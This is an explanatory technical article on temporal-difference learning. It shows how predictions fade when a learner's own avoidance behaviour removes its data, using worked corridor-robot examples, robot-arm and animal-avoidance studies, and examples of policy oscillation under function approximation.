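# Why temporal-difference predictions can be forgotten once the learner's own behaviour changes: on-policy and off-policy learning compared

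## Predictions, policies and the temporal-difference update

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of reinforcement learning methods for predicting long-run outcomes from a stream of experience. A TD learner moves each prediction towards the next signal it observes plus its own prediction one step later, so it can learn from every step without waiting for the final outcome. Richard Sutton described the idea in 1988 as a general way of making multi-step predictions, and researchers have since applied it to robots, game-playing programs and models of animal conditioning.

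People usually want a prediction so they can act on it. A robot that has learned to predict collisions can turn away whenever the prediction is high, but once it stops colliding, it also stops getting evidence about collisions. Depending on how the designer set up the learning, the prediction may then fade to zero, become outdated, change because of updates from other situations, or grow without limit. The result depends largely on whether the learner predicts the outcome of its own current behaviour (on-policy learning) or of some other way of behaving (off-policy learning).

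### What a prediction is about

At each time step the learner is in a state s, a description of its situation, and takes an action a. It then receives a new state s′ and some signals from the world. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, the policy "always drive forward" gives probability 1 to a single action.

The signal whose future sum the learner predicts is the cumulant, C. For collisions, C is 1 on a step that ends in a collision and 0 on every other step. The return is the sum of future cumulants, with later ones counting for less:

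G = C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …

The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far ahead the prediction extends, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) used discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 on a robot that took a step every tenth of a second, so the predictions covered about 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds.

The general value function v(s) is then the expected return from state s when the actions follow a stated policy. In the ordinary value function of reinforcement learning, the cumulant is reward, the signal the learner tries to maximise, but the mathematics doesn't require it to be. *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues) calls it a common oversight to think TD methods are suited only to a value function for the robot's own behaviour.

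In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) set out the general form of a prediction so that a robot could represent knowledge about the near future, for instance that driving on will soon end in a collision. They specify a prediction by its policy, its termination rule (which plays the role of the discount), a signal to add up along the way and a final signal on termination; a single cumulant can cover both signals. They define a learned prediction as accurate to the extent that its values match the value function for the specified policy. If that policy changes, values that were accurate may become inaccurate even though the learner has not changed.

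Engineers now use the same construction to predict machine failure. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) gives each failure mode a cumulant of 1 on the step where the machine fails in that mode. With γ = 1, the value is the probability that the machine will eventually fail that way, while a γ below 1 gives distant failures less weight than imminent ones. The setting contains no actions or maintenance decisions, so the forecasts cannot alter the data. If a maintenance crew replaced parts based on these forecasts, the data would change, because many of the predicted failures would never occur.

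### A robot in a corridor

The argument uses an invented example small enough to work out by hand. A robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. The far cell is two steps from the wall, and the near cell is one step away. Every episode starts in the far cell. Driving forward from there takes the robot to the near cell with C = 0. Driving forward from the near cell causes a bump, with C = 1, and ends the episode. Turning in either cell ends the episode with C = 0.

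With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always driving forward, the robot bumps the wall on the next step from the near cell, so v(near) = 1. From the far cell the bump comes one step later and is discounted once, so v(far) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A bump is certain from both cells under this policy, and v(far) is lower only because the bump comes later.

The robot has to find these values from experience. It keeps an estimate V for each cell and, after each step from s to s′, applies the simplest TD rule, known as TD(0):

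V(s) ← V(s) + α[C + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the old estimate for the state the robot has just left. C is the cumulant it observed on the step. V(s′) is its current estimate for the state it has reached, or 0 if the episode has ended. The sum C + γV(s′) is the target. The bracketed difference between the target and the old estimate is the TD error, and the step size α sets how much of that error the update removes. Using V(s′) in the target is called bootstrapping, because one estimate is updated partly from another, which may itself be wrong.

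With α = 0.5 and both estimates starting at 0, four episodes of driving straight into the wall go like this:

| Episode | Target for far | V(far) afterwards | Target for near | V(near) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 1 | 0.938 |

The first bump doesn't change the estimate for the far cell, because V(near) was still 0 when the robot left that cell in episode 1, so the target was 0 too. Information about the bump moves back one cell per episode, through the bootstrapped term. After ten episodes the estimates are 0.890 for the far cell and 0.999 for the near one. At the true values, both errors are zero: 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 in the far cell, and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in the near one.

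For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, TD(0) converges to the true values if every state keeps receiving updates and the step size α shrinks on a suitable schedule. Designers often hold α constant instead so that the learner can follow a changing world, but each new update in a state then multiplies the weight of everything learned there earlier by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, five updates leave the older experience with about 3% of its former influence. This is harmless as long as the new data concern the same policy as the old.

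### Target policy and behaviour policy

Learning a prediction involves two policies. The target policy is the way of behaving that the prediction is about, and the behaviour policy is the rule the robot actually uses to choose its actions. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same, as they have been so far, and off-policy when they differ.

The nexting robot of Modayil and colleagues learned on-policy. It followed the walls of a two-metre pen under one fixed rule, with a random action 5% of the time, and learned 2,160 predictions at once about what its sensors would read if it kept behaving this way. The robot in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) learned off-policy. Half the time it repeated its last action, and otherwise it picked one of five actions at random. It learned 795 predictions about policies it never followed for long during learning,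 such as continually driving forward or rotating clockwise. At each step the robot updated only the 159 predictions whose target policy matched the action it had just taken.

The matching prevents the learner from using the outcome of one action as evidence about another. Suppose the corridor robot is predicting what would happen if it always drove forward, but this time it turns in the near cell and observes C = 0. Plain TD(0) would count this as evidence that driving forward is safe, even though the robot turned. Off-policy methods commonly correct for this with an importance ratio, the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Here the ratio is zero because the target policy never turns.

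A correction of that kind changes how much an update counts, but it cannot produce an update in a state the robot did not visit. The behaviour policy alone determines the state distribution, which is the share of time steps the learner spends in each state, and therefore the share of updates each state receives. If the robot always drives forward, the two cells get equal numbers of updates. If it turns round in the far cell in nine episodes out of ten and drives on to the wall in the tenth, the far cell gets ten updates for every one in the near cell. If it always turns round in the far cell, the near cell gets no updates, whatever the target policy is.

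The nexting robot showed signs of this on real hardware. It once stopped beside a lamp to let its motors cool, which produced a run of unusual data. Modayil and colleagues report that the online learners began to predict the light sensor poorly, though the error later fell again to near that of the best fixed weights. Their error curve cannot be used to tell how much of the jump came from the unusual data and how much from damage to predictions that had been good. The predictions could recover because the robot went back to following the walls.

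### Shared weights

A table with one number per state works for two cells. It is hopeless for a robot with 53 sensors, which will hardly ever meet exactly the same readings twice. The usual answer is function approximation: the learner computes its predictions for many states from a shared set of weights. In the linear version each state has a list of features x(s), and the prediction is the weighted sum

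V(s) = w·x(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

The TD update now changes the weights, each in proportion to its feature:

w ← w + α[C + γw·x(s′) − w·x(s)]x(s)

The corridor robot has two features. The first is 1 whenever there is a wall within two steps, and the second is 1 only when the wall is one step away. Then x(far) = (1, 0) and x(near) = (1, 1), and the weights (0.9, 0.1) reproduce the true values exactly.

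The weights start again at zero, with α = 0.5. In the first episode, the step out of the far cell changes nothing, as before. The bump produces an error of 1, and both features are active, so the weights become (0.5, 0.5). This raises V(near) to 1 and V(far) to 0.5, even though the far cell's own update changed nothing. In the second episode, the far cell's target is 0.9 and its estimate is 0.5, so its update raises the first weight to 0.7. This also raises V(near) to 1.2, which is too high. The bump then lowers the weights to (0.6, 0.4). Over further episodes, the weights settle at (0.9, 0.1).

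Sharing weights between states makes learning practical, since experience in one state improves predictions in others. It also means that an update in one state can spoil a correct prediction in another. The nexting experiment used 6,065 features, of which 457 were active at any moment, so every update changed hundreds of weights that other situations also used. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the field's practical pitfalls the assumption that convergence in a table carries over to neural networks, where the sharing is even harder to trace.

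When states share weights and there are too few features, the state distribution can also change the final predictions, whereas in a table rare visits only slow learning. Suppose the robot has a single feature, equal to 1 in both cells, so that one weight w must serve as the prediction for both. The target policy is always to drive forward. In the far cell the average TD error is 0.9w − w = −0.1w, which lowers w slightly. In the near cell it is 1 − w, which raises w. When the cells get equal numbers of updates, these effects balance at w = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, a compromise between the true values of 0.9 and 1. If the far cell instead gets ten updates for every one in the near cell, with importance ratios correcting for the turns, the balance becomes 10 × 0.1w = 1 − w, which gives w = 0.5. This prediction is well below both true values, which have not changed.

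The error measure that White and colleagues minimise depends on the behaviour policy because it weights each state by how often that policy visits it. With some combinations of features and off-policy data, the updates do not balance and the learned weights diverge.

### State values and action values

The near cell has a single state value, v(near), which depends on the probability of each action there. Under a policy of driving forward half the time, v(near) is 0.5. An action value, q(s, a), is defined separately for each action. It is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. In the near cell, q(near, forward) = 1 and q(near, turn) = 0. Either action ends the episode, so these two values are the same for every policy.

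Learning a separate value for each action nearly removes the difficulty for the last step before the wall, but not for the step before that. The value q(far, forward) is 0.9 if the robot will go on to drive into the wall and 0 if it will turn in the near cell, so it still depends on the target policy. The learner also updates q(near, forward) from experience only when it drives forward in the near cell. If that action has its own table entry, evidence about turning doesn't change it, but the entry also gets no new evidence once the robot always turns.

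### Forgetting and correct updating

Suppose V(near) was 1 last week and is 0 today, and the robot now always turns in the near cell. The target policy determines whether this drop is an error. If V(near) is meant to predict the result of whatever the robot currently does, the true value has also dropped from 1 to 0, and the learner has tracked it correctly. If it is meant to predict what would happen if the robot drove forward, the true value is still 1 and the learner has forgotten it.

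Forgetting here means losing a prediction that would still be correct for its target policy. A prediction that changes because its target policy or the world changed has been updated, not forgotten. For example, if somebody removes a wall, the prediction of colliding with it should fall to 0 under any policy.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that an account of forgetting must not confuse it with justified updates to a learner's beliefs. Their formal measure is more abstract, because it measures inconsistency in the learner's predictions about its own future data without comparing them with a true value. In the corridor the true values are available, so the learner's predictions can be compared with them directly.

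Sanati and colleagues also distinguish forgetting from performance, because a learner can lose relevant knowledge with no immediate change in performance. For example, a corridor robot that turns by fixed habit avoids collisions whether V(near) is 1 or 0, so an engineer could not infer that value from its collision record alone.

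## What on-policy learning does when a prediction triggers an avoiding action

A robot that turns by fixed habit keeps turning regardless of its prediction. Suppose instead that the invented corridor robot has a reflex that makes it turn in the near cell if V(near) is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it drives into the wall. The prediction now determines whether the robot hits the wall, and that outcome then changes the prediction.

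The robot keeps one table entry per cell, learns on-policy and starts at V(near) = 0. Either action in the near cell ends the episode, so the target is C. With α = 0.1, a bump moves V(near) a tenth of the way towards 1, and a turn moves it a tenth of the way towards 0.

| Approach | V(near) on arrival | Action | C | V(near) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0, rising to 0.469 | drives forward | 1 | 0.522 after the seventh |
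| 8 | 0.522 | turns | 0 | 0.470 |
| 9 | 0.470 | drives forward | 1 | 0.523 |
| 10 | 0.523 | turns | 0 | 0.470 |
| 11 | 0.470 | drives forward | 1 | 0.523 |

One successful avoidance switches the reflex off. From then on, the robot hits the wall on every second approach, and V(near) settles into alternating between 0.526 and 0.474.

### Why the bump rate settles near the threshold

Write Vₖ for the estimate when the robot reaches the near cell for the k-th time, and Cₖ for what follows. Each approach changes the estimate by

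Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ = α(Cₖ − Vₖ)

Adding this up over n approaches cancels all the intermediate estimates on the left. Dividing by αn then gives

average C − average V = (Vₙ₊₁ − V₁)/(αn)

If the estimate returns to its starting value after n approaches, the right-hand side is zero, so the average cumulant over a repeating cycle equals the average prediction. Since C is 1 for a bump and 0 otherwise, the average cumulant is the bump rate.

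The reflex keeps the average prediction close to its threshold, θ. The robot turns only when V is at least θ, so a turn can't lower V below θ − αθ. It bumps only when V is below θ, so a bump can't raise V above θ + α(1 − θ). Once V is between these limits, which are α apart, it stays there, so the bump rate ends up within α of the threshold. In the example, the limits are 0.45 and 0.55, and the bump rate is 0.5.

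The averages are equal even if the reflex works imperfectly. If turning fails one time in ten and the robot hits the wall anyway, those failures keep the average prediction near 0.1 while the reflex stays on. With a threshold of 0.05 and a small α, the reflex would then rarely switch off. Imperfect avoidance therefore partly preserves the prediction, but the robot still hits the wall whenever turning fails.

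### Changing the threshold, the step size or the reflex

Lowering the threshold makes bumps rarer, but not proportionally so. With α still at 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 gives about one bump in seven approaches, and a threshold of 0.01 gives one in 24. Each bump raises V by nearly 0.1, and at such low thresholds V is falling back from that height for most of the cycle. A real robot's predictions are also noisy, so a very low threshold would make it turn away from harmless places.

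A smaller α brings the bump rate closer to the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 the robot still bumps into the wall about half the time. It also slows both learning and forgetting. With α = 0.01, the robot needs 69 bumps before the reflex first works, compared with seven at the larger α. If an engineer has already trained V(near) to 1, the robot avoids the wall 69 times before the prediction drops below 0.5, again compared with seven. In a short trial of a well-trained robot with a small α, the engineer could easily miss the fading.

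The designer could also make the reflex persist, so that once it fires, the robot turns away on, say, ten approaches in a row, whatever the prediction. V then falls from about 0.52 to 0.18, and the robot needs five bumps to bring it back above the threshold. The bump rate drops from a half to a third, but the bumps now come in runs of five. If the reflex lasts 50 approaches, V falls almost to zero and the robot needs seven bumps in a row to relearn the prediction, so the overall bump rate is about one in eight. The average prediction still equals the bump rate, but it is now well below the threshold because the robot keeps turning after V has dropped below it.

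### Right on average and wrong every time

On-policy learning estimates how often the robot's own behaviour leads to a bump in the near cell. This happens half the time, so V(near)'s average of 0.5 is correct by that standard.

The same prediction is close to useless as a warning, because the higher value comes before the safe outcome. The robot turns and avoids the bump when V is 0.526, but drives on and always bumps when V is 0.474. The squared error is 0.277 on every approach, slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant prediction of 0.5. No single value could be correct, because any estimate at or above the threshold makes the true value 0 and any estimate below it makes it 1.

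The robot has lost the knowledge that driving forward from the near cell always ends in a bump. A state value of about 0.5 could mean that the robot faces a solid wall and avoids it half the time, or that it always drives forward and somebody leaves a door closed half the time. These situations call for different behaviour. An engineer who wants a collision alarm needs a prediction of what would happen if the robot always drove forward, which requires off-policy learning.

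### Pavlovian control

The reflex is a simple example of Pavlovian control, in which a learned prediction triggers a response that the designer fixed in advance. The term comes from Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a signal that preceded food. Dayan and Berridge (2014) call a response Pavlovian when a cue triggers it because the cue predicts an important event, regardless of what the response achieves.

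In *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) describe a controller that takes one action when an event is present or its prediction crosses a threshold, and another action otherwise. They add that the best threshold depends on the prediction's timescale, its accuracy and the lead time the response needs. Learning changes only the prediction, which keeps the method simple, but the method can't adjust the response if it starts to make the prediction less accurate.

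This problem didn't arise for Pavlov's dogs, because salivating had no effect on whether the food came, whereas turning away from a wall does affect whether the bump comes.

Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton applied Pavlovian control to a robot in 2014. According to Günther, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, the robot had few sensors and learned to predict an impending collision. It used the prediction to take evasive action, which reduced the strain on its motors before any impact. The 2019 summary doesn't cover what happened to the prediction afterwards, so the experiment is evidence that Pavlovian control can work, but not that the prediction faded.

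A prediction can also bias behaviour without fully determining it. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), a TD learner attaches values to radio cues, and these values bias an agent's choices away from regions without GPS and towards gates it has to reach. If the bias leaves some chance of entering the avoided region, the learner will still collect some data there, in an amount that depends on how strong the bias becomes.

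### The loop on a robot arm

The clearest physical evidence comes from *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019). Five able-bodied people steered a robot arm from side to side in a 27-centimetre box, trying not to hit the walls. They wore blindfolds and listened to music that masked the sound of the arm tapping the walls. A vibration on the shoulder warned them when a TD prediction of the load on the arm's motor passed a threshold. The learner had acquired its predictions during a training session, when each person pushed the arm against the walls on purpose.

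The average load was significantly lower with this warning than with a vibration triggered by the load itself. People also spent less time at the edges of the box, so the states where contact happens became rarer in the data. Parker and colleagues remark that a system which succeeds in avoiding collisions "forgets" the workspace is there. They could not observe this in their tests, because they had frozen the weights by setting the step size to zero after training, to keep the assessment clear.

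*Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (Parker, Dawson and Pilarski, 2023) reports a later experiment in which learning stayed on. A conductive rod replaced the arm's hand and conductive tape lined the box, so the cumulant was electrical contact. An automatic controller swept the arm back and forth 50 times per trial. The arm backed off and reversed whenever the rod touched a wall or the prediction passed the threshold. The learner divided the arm's positions and speeds into 32 bins each, used γ = 0.9, and began every trial untrained.

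With TD(0), the arm needed the most contacts to learn where the walls were, and it kept making contact often. TD(0.9), which is TD(λ) with λ = 0.9, did much better. It also uses each error to update the states visited shortly before, so one contact raises the predictions along much of the approach. Even so, the predictions shrank over repeated sweeps until they fell below the threshold, and the rod hit the wall again. An off-policy method didn't stop this decline either.

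The arm's turning point moved outwards one bin at a time before each new contact. When the arm entered a bin it had not visited recently, the prediction jumped, because that bin still held what was learned from an earlier contact.

The corridor robot shows the same pattern if the reflex operates in both cells. The values start fully trained, at V(far) = 0.9 and V(near) = 1, and the reflex is switched on with a threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.1. For six episodes the robot turns in the far cell, and V(far) falls to 0.478, below the threshold. In the seventh episode the robot therefore drives on to the near cell and turns there. Because V(near) is still 1 when the robot arrives, the update raises V(far) to 0.520 without a bump.

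But every turn in the near cell also reduces V(near) by a tenth. After seven such turns it too has fallen to 0.478, and the robot hits the wall in the 17th episode. The extra cell only delays the first bump, which would have come in the eighth episode with a reflex in the near cell alone. From then on V(near) stays around 0.5, which makes the target for the far cell about 0.45, and the far-cell reflex never fires again.

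Parker and colleagues then tried what they call look-ahead TD, in which the arm still learns in the bin it occupies but turns according to the prediction stored one or more bins further on. In the corridor, the robot would read V(near) from the far cell and turn if it is high. It would then never enter the near cell, so V(near) would never change.

With a two-bin look-ahead, the automatic arm touched each wall only once. With one bin, it occasionally touched a wall even though the prediction had not faded, which the researchers attributed to physical causes such as play in the motors and inertia. A single human participant, steering by sound alone, still touched the walls repeatedly with two bins, probably because of delays in the sound and in the person's reactions. With four bins, one contact remained.

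Look-ahead preserves a prediction by keeping it away from new data, so if somebody moved the wall further out, the arm would keep turning at the old position and would not discover the change. The method also relies on the learner knowing which state comes next, which is easy for a joint moving along a line of bins but much harder for a robot with many sensors and several possible actions.

### Events that avoidance does not remove

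Acting on a warning doesn't always remove the evidence for it, even when the learner acts on it well. Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022), in *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, built a simulated task called the Frost Hollow. A player gathers heat in the middle of a row of seven locations. From time to time a cold wind blows and removes all the player's heat unless the player has reached one of the two ends. A second learner predicts the wind and sends the player a warning when the prediction crosses a threshold.

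The player's actions don't affect when the wind blows, and the predicting learner observes the wind wherever the player stands. The cumulant is 1 while the wind blows, whether or not the player gets cold, so sheltering every time removes none of the learner's data. If the cumulant were heat lost to the wind, perfect sheltering would make it zero and the warning would fade, as it does in the corridor.

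The choice of state also affects which predictions keep being updated. In the Frost Hollow, the predictor's features represent only the time since the last wind, which advances the same way wherever the player is. If the features had included the player's location, the predictor would have stopped updating its predictions for the middle of the row during the wind once the player always sheltered.

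A robot with a distance sensor could apply the same idea by predicting "a wall within ten centimetres" instead of "a bump". If the robot still comes that close before turning, the event keeps occurring and the prediction isn't forgotten. A robot that turned earlier would lose this evidence too. The new prediction is also about walls rather than impacts, so the robot would respond to a curtain the same way it responds to a concrete wall.

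### Why animals go on avoiding

Psychologists met this problem long before robot builders did, but they had to explain why avoidance persisted. In experiments published in 1953, Richard Solomon and colleagues placed dogs in a box with two compartments. A signal came on, and ten seconds later the dog received a strong shock through the floor. Jumping a barrier into the other compartment ended the shock, and a dog that jumped within the ten seconds avoided it. The dogs learned this quickly. When the experimenters stopped giving shocks, many of the dogs went on jumping at the signal for hundreds of trials.

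The corridor robot can't match this with a threshold of 0.5. For any α, raising V from 0 to 0.5 takes as many bumps as lowering it from 1 to 0.5 takes avoided approaches. Persisting for 200 trials requires an α of about 0.0035, and learning would then also take about 200 shocks. A very low threshold gets closer. With α = 0.02 and a threshold of 0.001, one bump is followed by 149 avoided approaches. But an animal with that threshold would flee even when its prediction was barely above zero, and it would still eventually go back and be shocked.

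The oldest of the main explanations is two-factor theory, which O. Hobart Mowrer put forward in the 1940s. The animal first learns to fear the signal through Pavlovian conditioning, then learns to jump because jumping reduces the fear. This explains how an animal can learn from a shock that doesn't happen. The theory doesn't easily explain why the jumping persists, since a signal that no longer precedes shock should stop causing fear, and practised animals often show little fear while they continue to respond.

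Later theorists gave safety a value of its own. When an animal expects a shock but reaches a safe place, the outcome is better than it predicted, and this strengthens the response that got it there. In 2008, Michael Moutoussis and colleagues built a TD model based on this idea, in which dopamine neurons signal the better-than-expected outcome. The model reproduces both how animals learn to avoid shocks and how they keep avoiding them even when they receive none.

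The persistence makes sense if the animal stores its predictions separately from its preferences among actions. While the animal still expects a shock, reaching safety produces a positive error, which strengthens its preference for jumping. As the expectation fades, the error shrinks to zero, and the preference stops growing but doesn't weaken. The animal can therefore keep jumping after its prediction of shock has largely gone, so a dog's hundredth jump is poor evidence that it still predicts the shock.

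According to a third explanation, protection from extinction, the prediction itself survives. Extinction is the loss of a learned response when the expected event stops coming. If the animal attributes the missing shock to its own jump, it has no reason to conclude that the signal has become harmless. The corridor robot could do something similar with two weights. Suppose it predicts a bump by adding a weight for the wall and a weight for turning, which counts only when the robot turns. Training has set the wall's weight to 1, and the turning weight starts at 0. Each time the robot turns and no bump follows, learning lowers both weights by the same amount. Over many turns they approach 0.5 and −0.5. As their sum approaches zero, so does the error, and the wall's weight stops falling. A reflex that responds to the wall when its weight is above 0.4 would therefore work indefinitely.

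Experiments on people support this account more directly than those on dogs, because people can report what they expect. In a 2009 study, Peter Lovibond and colleagues taught volunteers that a signal led to a shock and that pressing a button would cancel it. They then stopped the shocks, leaving the button available to only some of the volunteers. When the button was later removed, those who had still had it expected the shock more strongly than the others, because the safety response had preserved their expectation. The explanations are compatible, and an animal may well keep both a preference for jumping and some of its original fear.

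Pigeons show the reverse case, with food in place of shock. If a key lights up before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, even though the food would come anyway. In negative automaintenance, a peck cancels the food, but many pigeons still peck. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) models this as an interaction between Pavlovian learning and instrumental learning, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. The threshold calculation suggests one reason the pecking need not die out. Pecking cancels the food, which lowers the prediction, but when the pecking lapses, the food returns and raises the prediction again.

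### When a missing outcome produces no error

In all the TD calculations above, when an episode ends uneventfully, the learner treats C = 0 as a measurement and moves its prediction towards zero. Some brain circuits may follow a different rule, though this idea is still speculative. In the proposed circuit, a predictor is trained by default on its own output a fraction of a second later. Built-in circuitry can override this target with a high one when something painful happens, or with a low one when an alarm has gone on for a long time with no result.

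While the corridor robot is parked in the near cell, facing the wall, its inputs don't change, so under this rule its output doesn't change either. The target equals the prediction, the error is zero, and the robot learns nothing from the missing bump until the built-in circuitry activates. In a TD learner with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the prediction would shrink by 1% on every step, and V(near) would fall from 1 to 0.37 after 100 steps. The discount causes all of that loss, since with γ = 1 waiting would produce no error in the TD learner either.

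The circuit protects a prediction less well once the animal moves. When the animal's surroundings change, the new, lower output becomes the target for the earlier one, so walking away from danger can still reduce the fear. A quick escape may leave little time for this learning, and it takes the animal away before the low override arrives. Exposure therapy instead works by having people stay with what they fear until the alarm subsides, which on this account is when the override supplies an error to learn from.

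## When learned values choose every action: oscillating and unreliable policies

The corridor robot's reflex used one prediction to switch between two fixed responses. Most reinforcement learning systems instead learn a value for every available action and take the action with the highest value, which is called a greedy policy. Any change in the learned values can then change the behaviour in any state, and with it the data for all later learning.

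The standard methods still find the best policy if every action in every state has its own table entry and the learner keeps trying all of them. Problems can arise when states share weights. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, trace these problems to a mismatch between two steps of learning. The learner fits its values to be accurate in the states its current policy visits. It then chooses its next policy partly from its values for states the current policy rarely or never visits. Those values can be almost anything because they are by-products of fitting other states.

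### A policy that never settles

In Young and Sutton's first example, the learner starts in state A and makes a single choice, to go left through B and D or right through C and E. The cumulant is reward, with no discounting. The left path gives rewards of −1 and then +1, for a total of 0, while the right path gives −1 and then +3, for a total of 2, so going right is better. The true values of the later states are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, and they don't depend on what the learner does in A.

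The learner has only three weights: one for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D. Let p be the probability of going right. The best fit sets each shared weight to the average of its two true values, weighted by how often the policy visits each state:

weight for B and E = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 3 = 3p

weight for C and D = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 2 = 1 + p

The value of A is 2p, so the fitted weights are [2p, 3p, 1 + p].

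If the learner always goes left, p = 0 and the weights are [0, 0, 1]. These give exact values for A, B and D. But C shares its weight with D, so C also appears to be worth 1, and going right looks better. Once the learner always goes right, the weights become [2, 3, 2]. The values of A, C and E are then exact, but B has taken on E's value of 3, so going left looks better. The learner switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

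This is forgetting, because B is worth 0 under every policy. The learner estimated B correctly while it was going left, then lost that estimate through interference when it fitted E. Going left again corrects the estimate for B but makes the estimate for C inaccurate.

### When the worse policy always wins

The failure is worse if the left path gives its two rewards in the opposite order, +1 and then −1. The left total is still 0, but D is now worth −1. The weight for C and D becomes 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and the full set of weights is [2p, 3p, 3p − 1]. B appears to be worth exactly 1 more than C whatever p is, so the learner always ends up going left.

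| Example | Policy during fitting | Estimate for B (true value 0) | Estimate for C (true value 2) | Next greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | always left | 0 | 1 | right |
| Oscillating | always right | 3 | 2 | left |
| Worst case | always left | 0 | −1 | left |
| Worst case | always right | 3 | 2 | left |

Suppose the learner starts by going right. Its values for A, C and E are correct, so an engineer who checked only the states it visits would find no error. The learner then switches to the left path because B appears to be worth 3, and its return drops from 2 to 0. Fitting the left path corrects the value of B but also gives C the value of D, so the learner never goes back.

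With weights [2, 3, 2], the learner represents the values of the better policy exactly. But it chooses to go right only if the third weight is larger than the second, so no set of weights can both represent these values and make it go right. More exploration doesn't help, since with p = 0.5 the estimates are 1.5 for B and 0.5 for C, and left is still valued higher by 1. The learner covers both paths well at that setting, but it can't distinguish them with these three weights.

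If the rewards on the right path are also reversed, the weights are [2p, −p, 3p − 1], and each policy looks better under the values learned while following it. The learner then always goes left if p starts at or below 1/4, and always goes right otherwise.

Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, express the general danger as a bound. The gain from changing policy is at least

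(estimated advantage − value error) / (1 − γ)

The estimated advantage is how much better the new policy's actions appear to be than the old policy's. The value error is the size of the mistakes in the action values. Both are averaged over the states and actions that the new policy will visit. The bound doesn't include accuracy under the old policy. In the worst-case example, switching from right to left at state A appeared to gain 1, but the value of going left was 3 too high, so the learner lost 2.

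### Why removing bootstrapping does not help

These fits used the true values as targets, without bootstrapping, and no method of estimating returns could supply better targets. A learner that trained on the complete return after each episode would reach the same weights. Bootstrapping can add its own errors, but the problem here comes from fitting the values of one set of states and then using the fitted weights to choose between others.

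Young and Sutton also ran three learning algorithms on the examples, 30 times each. One was Q-learning, which bootstraps from the highest-valued next action, with actions chosen at random 5% of the time. The other two were actor-critic methods, in which a critic learns state values and an actor gradually raises the probability of actions that those values favour. One critic learned from complete returns and the other from TD(0). On the first example, Q-learning kept oscillating, while both actor-critic methods settled on a mixed policy that gave B and C about equal value. The two values are equal when 3p = 1 + p, which gives p = 0.5 and an average return of 1, half of what the better policy earns.

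All three algorithms consistently reached the worse policy in the worst-case example. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, then away from it as its values became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

A larger network can remove this particular conflict. Young and Sutton trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that computes action values with a neural network, on versions of the examples in which each state had its own range of inputs. With four hidden units, it reached good performance on all of them, though slowly on the worst case. With two hidden units, it oscillated on the first example. On the worst case, it learned values that favoured the inferior policy in 23 of 30 runs. In the other 7, the two actions ended up with similar values and the policy oscillated. A network can't always have enough units, because the world a robot acts in may be far larger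 than any network it can carry.

Policy-gradient methods avoid the problem by not using learned values to choose actions. One of them, REINFORCE, adjusts the action probabilities directly from complete returns. Its updates follow the slope of the expected return, so it can always settle at the best policy it can represent, although it may settle at a worse one. Designers reintroduce learned values mainly because complete returns are very noisy.

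### Oscillation in SARSA

SARSA is the classic on-policy method for learning action values. Its name comes from what each update uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. It moves q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the action it takes next. The usual policy is ε-greedy, which takes a random action with small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

In 1996 Geoffrey Gordon reported that SARSA with linear function approximation can chatter, meaning that its weights stay finite but never settle. In Gordon's example the learner first chooses between two actions that both give a reward of 0. One leads to a final reward of −1 and the other to −2, but the two final steps share a weight. The first two actions therefore have the same target, and their values differ only because the learner last updated them at different times. While the learner takes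 the route to −2, the shared weight falls towards −2 and lowers the value of the action it is taking, until the other action has the higher value. On the route to −1, the shared weight rises towards −1. Both action values rise towards it, and random variation can then reverse the choice.

A smaller step size slows the chattering without ending it. Gordon proved in 2001 that the weights stay within a bounded region if SARSA holds its policy fixed during each episode. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, review several later proofs that SARSA settles at a single point if its action probabilities change gently enough as the values change. An ε-greedy policy fails that condition because a tiny change in two nearly equal values can swap the two actions' probabilities. A softmax policy, which makes each action's probability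 proportional to exp(q/τ), can meet it. Lowering the temperature τ makes the policy favour higher values more strongly. With two actions whose values differ by 1, a temperature of 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives it more than 99.99%.

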